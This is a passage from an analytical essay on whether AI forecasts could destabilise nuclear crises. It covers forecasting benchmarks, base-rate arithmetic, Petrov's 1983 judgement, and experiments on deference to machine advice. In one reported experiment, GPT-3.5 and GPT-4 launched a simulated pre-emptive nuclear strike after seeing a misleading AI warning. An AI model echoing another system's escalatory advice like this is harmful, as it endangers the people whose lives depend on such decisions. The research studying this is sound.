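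Singer is probably right that a confident president will not obey a machine, but a forecast can still influence him. The leader with exposed bases has a threshold of 20 per cent, so he will raise the alert if a forecast moves his estimate from 15 per cent to 25. Singer's worry about miscalculation resembles Johnson's about synthetic foresight, though Singer is more concerned with deception and overconfidence than with vivid scenarios.

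### What experienced players did in 2023

For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran two tabletop games in early 2023 to find out whether a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They acted for a fictional country, Green, whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike. Without telling the players, the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did.

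The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups and varied only what each knew about Purple's AI. One group received an estimate of the AI's capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military moves. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds or average severity of the responses they chose. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest steps more often, though, ten times against four for those who did not know. Medium-strength moves that would test the rival made up 60 per cent of choices among players who did not know about the AI and 36 per cent among those who did.

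Purple then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers and as many as 20 of Orange's personnel. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about the AI tended to favour disrupting Purple's decision-making, while the others tended to favour destroying its weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

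In the third round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, early warning radars and main airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. This time, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left both sides room to back down, while the others chose a harsher conventional response, hoping that a heavy blow would prevent a wider war and make up for what they did not know. In both the second and third rounds, the groups gave similar ratings of the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation.

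The researchers took these results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. But the games were too small to rule out important effects. If the players were evenly divided, the researchers could reliably have detected only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Players also discussed their choices in groups, so the choices were not fully independent. The one significant difference may be a false positive, because the researchers reported at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

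The design also left out vulnerable weapons, the condition that matters most to Horowitz's argument. Green had a secure second-strike force in every game, so the results cannot show whether players without one would have behaved differently. The researchers did not test what happens when players receive their own AI forecast. Purple followed a script, so players could not calm it by showing restraint or frighten it by going on alert. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and a comparison with a rival that has no AI.

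AI has also changed a great deal since the games, which took place only months after ChatGPT's release. The players mostly discussed AI as software for processing intelligence and detecting patterns. The researchers reasoned that a system trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. A language model can now write a detailed case that an attack is imminent and estimate the probability. By August 2026 a Heritage Foundation commentary was urging the American military to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. The 2023 results provide little evidence of how officials would respond to a system that can argue with them.

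### Confidence is also an estimate

The leader with submarines waits because she believes her rival cannot find them. She cannot observe this directly, so her navy infers it from how quiet the submarines are, what it knows about the rival's sensors and whether anything seems to be following them. AI can change this belief just as it can change a forecast of the rival's plans.

Suppose her software reports that the rival may have learned to track the submarines. On the earlier figures, an alert would prevent a loss of 10 if the submarines are safe. If they are not, she is as exposed as the other leader, and an alert would prevent a loss of 160. Once she thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the rival can track them, her threshold falls below 60 per cent and she raises the alert, although the forecast of an attack has not changed.

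Such doubts are sometimes reasonable. Winter-Levy says that at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes Chinese strategists' growing concern about how vulnerable their own forces are.

A mistaken belief about vulnerability can also be dangerous. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors cheap enough for a leading state to disarm its rival. States that merely believed a rival could do this would have reason to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launching on warning. Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead because, as *Superintelligence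 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Governments have misjudged even weapons they could count. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and thinks these mistakes contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

Those who put weapons first can reply that a disarming strike would still be extraordinarily difficult, since a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers can also move after someone spots them and before a missile arrives. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would trust an AI system without question if it reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. But these difficulties restrain an attacker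 more than they reassure a defender, who may raise the alert over a modest doubt that its weapons would survive.

Beliefs about what a rival wants can change in the same way. A leader who thinks her rival wants an island may be willing to bargain, but if an AI system persuades her that he intends to destroy her state, she may accept risks she would otherwise refuse. Better information could also calm her, for instance by showing that nobody is following her submarines.

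Weapons still make a large difference, because a leader with many well-hidden submarines needs stronger evidence to fear losing them all. But her confidence in those submarines can change within hours, much faster than she could build more. States with few, exposed weapons have the least protection against an alarming estimate, and by Horowitz's reasoning they are also the most likely to take risks with unreliable AI.

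## How accurate AI forecasts are, and what that means for rare attacks

A leader whose weapons are exposed to attack may raise the alert level because software has put the chance of an attack at 60 per cent. Her decision should depend partly on how accurate such software is. AI forecasts on everyday political and economic questions are now about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. But nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good system's warnings of one would mostly be false alarms.

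### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, but calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge the same ten border disputes, and four of the disputes lead to fighting. Anna gives every dispute a 40 per cent chance. Ben gives 80 per cent to five disputes, four of which lead to fighting, and zero to the other five, which all stay peaceful. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben has identified which disputes are likely to lead to fighting.

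The Brier score rewards Ben for this. For each forecast, take the probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Anna scores (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24, and Ben scores (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.08.

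The Brier score is much less useful for measuring skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 1,000. A forecaster who says zero every month scores 0.001, which looks almost perfect. Another picks out ten dangerous months, including the month of the attack, gives each a 10 per cent chance of an attack and says zero for the rest. She scores 0.0009. A leader would much rather have her advice, but the two scores differ by only 0.0001.

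### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is a public test of AI forecasting. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from databases that cover subjects such as prices, economic statistics and violent incidents.

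In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system then became the first to rank above their median forecast on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

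Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cup each season in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. That summer an AI system won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck matters a great deal over fifty questions.

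*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares the cups to exhibition matches. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. The models' main advantage is how much research they can do. In half an hour, a model can do work that would take de Neufville a week, and Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. The models still make mistakes with probabilities, miss connections and are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning.

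Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points a question, a gap that would be unsurprising if the teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in the summer. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points.

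Two separate tests now find little or no difference between the best AI systems and very good human forecasters, although a small gap does not prove that they are equal. Metaculus's 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring round ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 points ahead.

### Three objections from Good Judgment

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. To compare them with newer AI systems, the organisers have to estimate how well the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that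 this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem of an old baseline because its professionals are still competing. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus in July for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and cited Metaculus's report that professionals had won every round by a large margin. That is no longer true of the 2026 results, so the old baseline is not a good reason to doubt that AI has caught up.

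Good Judgment also thinks the questions are too easy. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Forecasters can get much of the answer to each from sports statistics or climate records. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations on which there is little data. A leader in a nuclear crisis would be asking about that kind of situation too, so good forecasts about football and the weather are weak evidence of skill at recognising a secret plan for war.

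The third objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price of each market question, which is in effect a crowd's estimate of the probability. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems, and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten the price.

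ForecastBench turns Brier scores into an index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that 50 on this index is as good as always saying 50 per cent, and 100 is perfect. Dominus calculated these scores for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
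| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of them mentioned the price in explaining their forecasts. So copying does not make the comparison unfair, and both Cassi's system and the superforecasters seem to have added something to the price. But the scores of the simpler models show how much a forecaster can owe to the crowd. (The index is hard to compare across dates. The superforecasters had 80.3 in April, and they lost almost five points without changing a forecast, because the index also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.)

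Good Judgment supports its case with a Financial Times test of forecasts about American interest rates. An AI system matched the market's accuracy, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI system's estimate at one point fell below 90 per cent. The Fed did cut rates, but this is only one decision, and Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, chose to highlight it.

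Relying on prediction market prices would be a bigger weakness in a nuclear crisis, because the few people who know a rival's plans are unlikely to bet on whether it will attack. The price would mostly reflect public news that the AI system had already read.

### Forecasts of real wars

The closest test of AI in a crisis like the leader's comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March. At each moment they gave five language models only the news published by then and asked for probabilities. There were 42 questions with checkable outcomes, and none of the models could have learned about the war in training.

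The researchers scored forecasts as 1 minus the average gap between the probability given and the outcome, so a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.79 on questions about oil, gas and shipping, and 0.74 on the outbreak of the war. They averaged 0.67 both on whether the war would cross new thresholds, such as drawing in more countries, and on political signals, such as what Iran's new leadership intended. They did worst, at 0.55, just after nine countries had become involved and Israel had begun a ground invasion of Lebanon.

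The pattern makes sense, because a model can work out that halting Qatar's gas production will raise gas prices without knowing anyone's secret intentions. A leader in a nuclear crisis mostly needs answers that depend on those intentions. But the pattern comes from a small sample of 9 questions on economics and 20 on thresholds and signals. The scoring method also rewards overconfidence, which the Brier score does not. Under this method, someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

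The models' reasoning was mixed. The day before the strikes, they all described war as near. Yet GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also gave fairly high probabilities that the United States would prefer sanctions or diplomacy, because mediators had reported progress in talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more consistently that the American build-up had gone too far for that. Once the strikes began, several models correctly predicted that Iran would not hold back as it had in June 2025. This counts against Brenner's expectation that a model will go wrong when a government breaks with its past. But GPT-5.4 also predicted that Iran would answer attacks on military targets in kind, and Iran went on to hit civilian targets across the Gulf.

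Li and colleagues also asked the models whether anyone might use nuclear weapons. The models rated this very unlikely and predicted nuclear threats instead. They were right, but answering "no" every day since 1945 would also have been right. The models also had far more information than they would before a surprise attack, since the United States had massed its forces openly and the researchers had collected 1,787 articles by the last of the 11 moments.

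An AI system may also base its forecast on a country's reputation instead of on what is happening there. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether deaths from armed conflict would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in the next 30 days. The test covered 660 cases in 22 countries, and the models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that the English-language press rarely covers, including Myanmar and Yemen. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023.

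A simple logistic regression, given eleven facts about recent violence and no country name, did better than both language models. Nemkova scored each method on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its warnings that were right and the share of escalations it caught. The regression scored 0.40 and Llama 0.37. GPT-4o scored 0.33, the same as predicting escalation every time. Adding three months of event counts to the prompt lowered Llama's score to 0.25 and GPT-4o's to 0.17.

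Both language models date from 2024 and could not search the news, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurate today's forecasting systems are. The regression also had more detailed data than either model. But the mistake is worth testing for in newer systems, because a model given thousands of articles about a hostile rival might predict hostility whatever the rival's forces were doing. About seven in ten of the regression's warnings were false alarms, and it missed about four in ten escalations, even though escalation was fairly common, occurring in one case out of five.

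### When rapid growth stops

More capable models usually make better forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger report an exception. They asked 29 language models to predict quantities whose growth was accelerating but might suddenly stop. Each model forecast a range of values, including an upper value that it gave a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded. The more capable models tended to set that value much too high.

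In one experiment, researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. More capable models generally forecast these epidemics less accurately, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When cases grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. Results also reversed in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models were better at predicting cases two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks, by which time most outbreaks had passed their peak.

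The more capable models were better at spotting the exponential trend, but they relied on it too heavily. Given figures from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices. It still extrapolated the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Scores on yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. Suppose two models forecast how many missile launchers will leave their bases in the next week. Both give a 95 per cent chance that more than ten will leave, but one is 90 per cent sure that the number will stay below 40, and the other is 90 per cent sure only that it will stay below 4,000. If 20 launchers leave, both models get the same excellent Brier score on whether more than ten would leave, but a leader who saw the full forecasts might react to them very differently. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable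 models did better on yes-or-no questions about a strategy game but worse at predicting the quantities themselves.

A nuclear crisis can grow and stop in this way, with each side answering an alert with a larger one until the leaders strike a bargain, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962. A model that extended the trend would overestimate how bad the crisis could get, just when an overestimate could do the most harm. But the evidence that models make this mistake comes from series of numbers, often given without any explanation of what they measured. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country removed the problem, though telling them that the numbers showed hyperinflation made no difference. A model used in a crisis would have plenty of context. Some crises also do not stop in time, and a high estimate would then be right.

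### If she raises the alert, what will they do?

The leader needs two conditional forecasts of an attack, one if she raises the alert and one if she does not. AI seems to be worse at these. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was improving gradually but was probably still worse than the top superforecasters. They expected to have a better measurement within a few months.

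Even a perfectly calibrated conditional forecast can mislead her. Suppose there have been 200 crises, half of them grave and half mild. Leaders usually raised the alert in the grave ones and seldom did in the mild ones. These are invented results:

| Type of crisis | Fighting after an alert | Fighting without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | 36 of 90 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Mild | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
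| All | 37 of 100 (37%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

An alert halves the chance of fighting in both kinds of crisis. But a forecaster who does not know which kind of crisis it is would put the chance of fighting at 37 per cent with an alert and 26 per cent without, and over many crises those figures would prove accurate. A leader who took them to show the effect of her choice would wrongly conclude that an alert is dangerous. She needs a causal forecast, which compares the same crisis with and without the alert.

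Alexander describes one way to produce it. The forecaster makes a separate conditional forecast for each combination of circumstances that might matter, then compares combinations that differ only in the leader's choice. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important circumstance. In a nuclear crisis, the missing circumstance could easily be how frightened the rival is or what its leader has already decided in private.

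Nobody can rerun a real crisis to check a causal forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building empires, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This could show how much accuracy AI loses as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. It would be weaker evidence about whether AI can predict what a frightened government will do, because the players in the game are programs with nothing at stake.

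Small errors matter more here than in an ordinary forecast. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 4 per cent if the leader raises the alert and 6 per cent if she does not. A system that reverses these figures is wrong by only two points on each, but it gives her the wrong advice. She will never find out about the error, because she can make only one of the two choices.

### The chance of nuclear war by 2045

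The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a survey that asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the specialists and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over twenty years, those are annual chances of about 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000.

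The superforecasters have a better record on ordinary questions, which is some reason to prefer their number. But they earned that record on events that happen fairly often and within months. No one has a record on nuclear catastrophes, because there has never been one. Waiting will not help much either. The superforecasters give a 99 per cent chance that no such catastrophe will happen by 2045, and the specialists give 95 per cent. If none happens, someone who had thought the two groups equally believable would then favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49. So even a reader who rejects Brenner's view that probabilities cannot capture the future cannot check these forecasts.

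The same survey asked which policies would reduce the risk. Respondents expected the most from a crisis communication channel between several governments, and less from no-first-use pledges or from ending the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. These answers depend on forecasts of how a policy would affect events nobody has seen, so they have no track record either.

### What a single warning is worth

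Suppose a system looks at the evidence each week and either warns of an attack or stays silent. It detects 95 per cent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in only 2 per cent of the weeks when no attack is coming. Before the warning, the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent. In 100,000 such weeks, attacks would be coming in 100, and the system would warn of 95 of them. It would also raise 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 weeks. The chance that a warning is true is therefore:

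95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

A system that sounds 95 per cent reliable would give about 21 false alarms for every correct warning. Most people would expect far fewer, because they think about how often the system detects an attack and forget how rare attacks are.

The same warning is more likely to be true if there was already good reason to fear war. If the chance of an attack before the warning was 5 per cent, attacks would be coming in 5,000 of the 100,000 weeks. The system would give 4,750 true warnings and 1,900 false ones, so about 71 per cent of its warnings would be true.

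A second system can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes. These are the results for different starting probabilities and combinations of systems, each with the same 95 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms:

| Chance before the warning | Who warns | Chance after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One system | 4.5% |
| 5% | One system | 71% |
| 0.1% | Two independent systems | 69% |
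| 0.1% | Two systems, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 8% |
| 0.1% | Two systems that always make the same mistakes | 4.5% |

Two independent systems would both raise a false alarm in only 0.04 per cent of harmless weeks, so their agreement is strong evidence. If they always raise false alarms together, the second warning adds nothing. The fourth row is the most worrying because sharing only half of the false alarms removes most of the benefit of a second system. Two language models trained on much the same text and reading the same news reports might easily share that many. A satellite image and an intercepted message are more likely to be wrong for different reasons, unless the rival has planted both.

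These differences could change what a government does. In the earlier example, raising the alert was worthwhile if the chance of attack was above 80 per cent for the leader with submarines at sea, or above 20 per cent for the leader with exposed bases. Neither should raise it at 4.5 per cent, but the leader with exposed bases should at 71 per cent. His decision may therefore depend on whether the chance beforehand was 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent.

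Nobody knows that starting figure. If two advisers disagreed about it by a factor of five, as the specialists and the superforecasters did about 2045, one might start from 5 per cent and the other from 1 per cent. The same warning would raise the first adviser's estimate to 71 per cent and the second's to 32 per cent. The detection rate is also uncertain, because engineers have no real nuclear attacks on which to test it. They can count false alarms in peacetime, but a crisis may produce more because more forces are moving.

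A forecast given as a probability needs different treatment. If a well-calibrated forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent, that figure already reflects how rare attacks are, and a leader who lowered it because attacks are rare would be counting that rarity twice. She should ask what starting probability the system used and what evidence changed it. If the system began at 0.1 per cent and ended at 60, something very unusual must have happened, and her staff should be able to tell her what it was.

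### Petrov's reasoning

The same arithmetic applies to Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to treat a satellite report of five American missiles as a false alarm. He doubted the report because the warning system was new and he expected a real attack to be larger.

His first reason implies a higher rate of false alarms. Suppose he expected the new system to detect 95 per cent of real attacks, but also to raise an alarm in 10 per cent of cases when there was no attack. Suppose too that he put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent before the alarm, which is high, because relations with the United States were very bad and the Soviet Union was already running a programme to forecast a Western attack. The alarm would then raise the chance of an attack to about 33 per cent, far less than the 71 per cent that a better-tested system would have justified.

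The number of missiles then matters even more. Suppose that only 2 per cent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The report of five is then 25 times more likely if the alarm is false. A chance of 33 per cent means odds of 1 to 2, and dividing those odds by 25 gives 1 to 50:

(1/2) × (0.02 / 0.50) = 1/50

The chance of an attack falls to about 2 per cent. If Petrov had started from a 0.1 per cent chance, it would have fallen to about 0.04 per cent.

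A second satellite might not have helped Stanislav Petrov, because one of the same design with a similar view might also have registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. A ground radar would have been a better check, because sunlight could not have caused a false alarm in it in the same way.

A language model could make Petrov's argument today if someone told it how new the system was and how many missiles it had reported. A program that only classified images would repeat the alarm. But the argument depends heavily on the assumption that a real attack would be large. If Petrov had thought that one attack in five might begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the chance of a real attack would have fallen only from 33 per cent to about 17. Sherman Kent's analysts made a similar assumption in 1962, that Khrushchev would be cautious, and were wrong. An attacker who knew that Soviet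 officers would dismiss a launch of five missiles would have had a reason to start with a launch that small.

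## Whether decision-makers defer to a machine's estimate

Stanislav Petrov doubted his warning system and was right. A leader who sees a software estimate of a 60 per cent chance of attack could question it as he did, or she could treat it as settled. Researchers have observed both responses in experiments. In the experiment closest to this situation, people who received an AI warning chose to launch a nuclear strike more than three times as often as people who did not. In experiments on military targeting, soldiers were often reluctant to act on an AI system's advice.

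### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine more than the evidence warrants, can lead people to act on a wrong alert or to do nothing because no alert came. Failures to act are easy to overlook. If software classifies a missile brigade's departure as routine, an analyst who trusts it may never open the satellite image. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is the better guide.

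Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems killed three people. The automated equipment for tracking aircraft and telling friend from enemy had failed, and standard practice favoured leaving the automatic settings on. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

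A leader should follow a machine's advice if the system is well calibrated and she has nothing better, so following it is not a bias in itself. To show that someone defers too much, an experimenter has to know how much trust the advice deserved, and many experiments do not establish that.

Greater accuracy can also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and with an accurate machine it nearly always confirms the answer.

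A more accurate system can let more errors through if analysts check it less. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's alerts are wrong, and analysts check 90 per cent of all alerts and catch every error in those they check. One alert in 100 is then both wrong and unchecked. Engineers then reduce the error rate to 2 per cent. The analysts now rarely find a mistake, so they check only 40 per cent of alerts, and the share that are wrong and unchecked rises to 1.2 per cent. The remaining errors may also be concentrated in unusual situations, such as a nuclear crisis.

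### An AI warning about North Korea

In the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao asked 113 people to play through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack, and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike.

Some players also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated the assessment. It drew only on the same 25 indicators the players saw. After each of the first four crises, the players learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw sound AI assessments every time. Another saw the AI fail once, with a clearly unreasonable warning about a low-risk crisis.

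In the fifth crisis the indicators were not alarming, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Earlier experience of the AI | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 8.8% |
| Reliable AI | Four sound assessments | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed | Three sound assessments and one plainly wrong | 9.1% |

These percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean 3, 11 and 4 launches. The effect of the reliable AI is therefore about eight extra launches. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. The AI probably made people more willing to launch, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

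The AI seems to have changed what people believed as well as what they did. Those with the reliable system gave higher estimates of their own for the danger. Across the five crises, people tended to launch once they thought a North Korean attack was more than about 61 per cent likely. Anyone who adopted the AI's figure of 67 per cent would have passed that threshold.

They had little reason to trust it so much. A system that is right only 70 per cent of the time has about a 24 per cent chance of getting four answers in a row right (0.7⁴). A leader's staff might have years of good experience with a system, but almost all of it would come from peacetime.

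Seeing the AI fail once was enough to remove the effect, so showing people such failures is a possible form of training. But the AI was wrong in the fifth crisis, so ignoring it was the correct choice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who had seen it fail were weighing its advice more carefully or had stopped listening, in which case they would also ignore a correct warning.

The experiment has other limits. About two-thirds of the players reported no significant relevant expertise, and Tao tested the misleading advice in only one crisis. No group received the same advice from a human, so players might have deferred just as much to a confident human adviser. The AI also recommended a strike as well as giving an estimate, and the estimate alone might have had less effect.

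Tao thinks deference could be weaker in a real crisis, because leaders would make more effort when the stakes were real and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But it could also be stronger, because leaders would be under more stress and their software might analyse thousands of indicators that no person could review.

Asking a second AI system to check the first might not help. Tao also ran the experiment on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times per condition. Neither model launched in the fifth crisis without the AI warning, but with it GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Current models may behave differently, but a government that wants an independent second opinion should avoid showing the second model the first one's answer.

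### Telling friend from enemy

Larger experiments have used simpler decisions. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

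People changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the adviser was well tested, they switched most often for the human. They switched more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they expected an untrained person to make more mistakes than an unfinished program.

Participants' background in AI also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn measured it with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more recognise its limits.

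But a person who switches may be correcting a mistake, so these rates do not measure bias directly. People who got every practice question wrong switched after more than 25 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. This difference is sensible, because people who cannot identify the aircraft have more to gain from advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the nine-country study who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the civilians switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent.

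Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the civilians followed it an estimated 18 per cent of the time and the cadets 8 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Adjusting for practice scores matters because the cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

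Kahn and colleagues also report that civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. These figures probably exaggerate aversion. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and their totals are about as large as the number of all the easy rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to have counted as rejections the cases in which people started with the right answer, received the same answer from the AI and kept it.

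The cadets switched more often when their adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. These results are encouraging for military training, which Kahn and colleagues think may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the civilians took the test three years earlier, in 2022, so the cadets' judgement may also reflect the rapid progress in AI they had seen since then.

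People can identify an aircraft by comparing its wing shape with a picture, but leaders judging a rival's intentions have no similar reference for recognising a frightened government. In the nine-country study, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, where the researchers hid more of the aircraft. If this pattern carries over, people may defer more when they judge intentions, because they have less evidence of their own to weigh against the machine's answer.

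### Approving a strike

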